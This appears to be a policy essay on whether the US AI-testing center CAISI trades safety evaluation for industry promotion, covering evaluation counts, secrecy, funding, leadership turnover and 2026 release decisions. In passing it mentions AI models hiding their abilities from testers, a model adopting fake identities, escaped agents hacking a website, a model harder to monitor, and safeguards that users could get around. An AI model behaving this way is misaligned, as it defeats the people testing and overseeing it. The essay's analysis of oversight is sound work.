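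Closer access helps, but companies may not let evaluators publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed evaluators internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained quite uncertain. Elsewhere, safety claims still rest on tests by the developers or by assessors the developers chose, a problem described in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

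AI safety is harder to measure than AI growth, and the gap is probably widening. Growth figures may be flawed, but they are published every year and tied to targets.

### What would a count of evaluations reward?

An agency that can't measure risk may count its evaluations instead, and the count can distort its safety work even if nobody in the agency cares about industry growth.

Suppose a team of testers has 400 working weeks a year. A standard set of automated tests on a model takes 4 weeks, and an investigation into whether a model hides its abilities from testers takes 40. If the team runs only standard tests, it completes 100 evaluations. If it spends half its time on investigations, it completes 50 standard tests and 5 investigations, or 55 evaluations. The team then looks about half as productive, and a manager whose budget depended on the count would drop the investigations. Protecting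 the safety budget from the promotion side of the agency wouldn't help, because the standard tests would displace the investigations within the safety budget.

Wilson observed that workplace inspectors wrote up minor hazards that were easy to prove, and this example applies that observation to AI testing. There is no evidence that CAISI's managers have made this choice. The best available figure for CAISI's published work is more than forty evaluations, and it comes from a weak source, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Each evaluation counts once in that figure, whether it took a week of automated testing or months of investigation.

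AI may make the imbalance worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Software can already run and score standard tests, but people still have to design new ones. If that continues, running tests, which is easy to count, will take less work, while designing them will still depend on a small supply of experts. Managers will then be more tempted each year to judge the work by the number of tests run. This is a conjecture about the next few years, and better models could prove it wrong.

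### Do safety and growth compete?

Industry promotion and AI safety work compete most directly over decisions. If a government holds back a model for three months, the developer loses three months of sales of that model, and hiring more government staff would not prevent that loss.

The competition for staff is less certain. An engineer who can test whether a model helps people build weapons can also test whether it helps scientists analyze genes. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, started a program in July 2026 to compare how well AI systems perform, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety. This work and safety testing could become substitutes if NIST can't hire enough people with the skills they share. None of the reports about CAISI mentions testers moving to the new program.

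The best argument against the crowding-out theory is that safety work helps the industry grow. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a version of this argument in June when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research. He said in the announcement (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that more of this research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem". His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That article gives the example of car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Buyers can use these results to choose a car, and a hospital might want similar results when choosing an AI system.

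But testers still have a fixed number of hours to divide, so safety work is protected under this argument only if it also raises the growth figure used to judge officials, and does so soon enough. Suppose an hour of promotion raises this year's figure by 1, and an hour of safety work raises it by 0.3 because customers gain confidence. An official who finds both equally tiring and cares only about the figure will still spend every hour on promotion.

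The argument also applies to some safety work better than to the rest. A study that reassures buyers or finds faults in a foreign competitor serves both goals, but a study that might stop an American release does not. If officials valued safety only for its effect on adoption, we would expect many studies of the first kind and few of the second. CAISI's study of DeepSeek fits this pattern, but a single study is also consistent with many other explanations, including an honest interest in the security of Chinese models.

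### Do budgets and careers follow growth?

The crowding-out theory has the least support for its assumption that CAISI's budget rises and falls with measured results. The multitask model requires such a link, but nobody has shown that one exists. ABC News reports that CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. That may mean the government cares little about safety testing, but it doesn't show that CAISI's funding depends on measured results.

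Its directors don't seem to have kept or lost their jobs because of any metric either. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, too soon for any export figure or count of evaluations to have changed enough to explain it. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent leader.

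Political approval probably matters more than any statistic. By November the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News quotes critics who worry that the center's findings could be changed or softened to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both sides expect officials to respond to what the White House wants, though they disagree about what that will be.

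The White House's priorities have changed quickly. In May, President Trump called off an executive order on AI safety over concerns that it would inhibit growth, according to a DIGITIMES headline that appears beside Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. On June 2 the president signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. Less than two weeks later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. An official who had focused entirely on promoting the industry in May would have seemed at odds with the White House by mid-June.

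The events of June suggest that the administration wants growth but also fears that foreign adversaries or criminals will use American models. National security is a third goal, and it can give officials reason both to test models strictly and to avoid publishing the results. If the administration cared only about growth, weak safety testing would be the result it wanted, as logging probably was for the people who funded the Forest Service, and better measures of risk would change little.

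Secrecy could weaken safety work by reducing testers' career incentives, which in Tirole's model depend on future employers seeing an official's results. A tester who finds a serious flaw can't show the finding to a university or research institute if it stays inside the government. On this reasoning, the halt to CAISI's publications removed one of the few personal rewards for careful testing. Any effect should appear first as trouble recruiting and keeping good testers. CAISI has lost staff, but nobody has publicly explained why.

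### What do the staff care about?

AI testing attracts people with technical training, and professional norms can protect work that nobody rewards. In the model of Dewatripont and colleagues, professionals know whose respect they want. For an AI tester, those people include researchers at METR, universities and AI companies, who can tell a good evaluation from a shallow one. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to carry out policy for the public's benefit.

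No published survey covers what CAISI's staff think their main job is, so the strength of their sense of mission is unknown. People who care most about safety might be the first to leave a center that can't publish, or the most determined to stay. Professional pride may also be misdirected, since a researcher can win respect for an elegant new test that has little to do with the largest risks. In nursing homes, nonprofit status didn't stop managers from neglecting the care that outsiders couldn't see.

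Britain's AI Security Institute offers some evidence for the optimistic view. Its department has a partnership with Anthropic, but the institute still published a report in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities", as Irwin describes. A duty to promote the industry evidently doesn't always stop a testing body from publishing findings that embarrass a partner. Stable funding and a director recruited under civil service rules may have helped, but one comparison between two countries can't show that they did.

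Public incidents may also force politicians to pay attention to neglected safety work. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to Hiscott and colleagues. In early September, however, Irwin found that the Senate was still in recess and that politicians were focused on other things. The pressure took months to produce even draft laws, with three serious proposals in Congress by December. It will probably favor protection against the kind of failure that has already made the news, such as escaped agents hacking a website, over failures that may leave no visible trace, such as a model giving a thousand people slightly better advice about making a weapon.

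### Signs of displacement

If promotion were crowding out safety work, evidence should appear before any disaster. Three especially useful signs would be testers moving to other work, adverse findings staying unpublished, and governments delaying fewer releases than their own test results justify.

The best evidence would be the hours a body's technical staff spend on safety tests, performance comparisons and help for companies, before and after someone starts judging the body on growth. None of the three bodies seems to publish such figures. The reports of departures from CAISI don't include where people went. Losing a tester to an AI company hurts the center, but it is an example of displacement only if the center fills promotion jobs faster than safety jobs. The clearest case of divided attention is Raman, who has to run both CAISI and the much larger institute that contains it. That arrangement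 followed a resignation, and nobody has linked it to a growth target.

**Unpublished adverse findings.** In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of leading models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and to work with other agencies. Some officials thought the June executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

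The administration has been just as secretive about its standards. It completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite having reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit.

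This is strong evidence that the public can see less of the government's safety work than before, but weak evidence of crowding out, since the reported reason was national security and the order covered both favorable and adverse findings. If CAISI were biased toward industry, it would publish its reassuring results and its criticisms of Chinese models but withhold its criticisms of American ones. If the center starts publishing again, outsiders could check for this bias by comparing what it releases with everything it tested. They would need a list of completed tests, though the contents could stay secret.

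The government's most dramatic decision so far about an AI release went against the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government put export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Officials worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public.

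A government that cared only about growth would be unlikely to have done this to a company worth almost $1 trillion. But customers were already using the models, so no earlier check had stopped their release. This one decision also doesn't show how many other models officials examined, or how many they allowed despite concerns.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is a possible test of whether promotion crowds out safety work. Irwin reports that it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". Federal testers may have examined the model and found the risk acceptable, objected and been overruled, or not looked closely. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government publishes neither its findings nor its standard.

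If the administration is in effect approving models before release, as Hashim and colleagues report, it could publish when testing of each model ended, whether the testers recommended release, and when officials allowed it. None of this would reveal how to misuse the model. A growing number of releases against the testers' advice would be much better evidence of neglect than a fall in the number of tests, but it wouldn't show whether officials were chasing a growth figure or had decided that the benefits were worth the risk.
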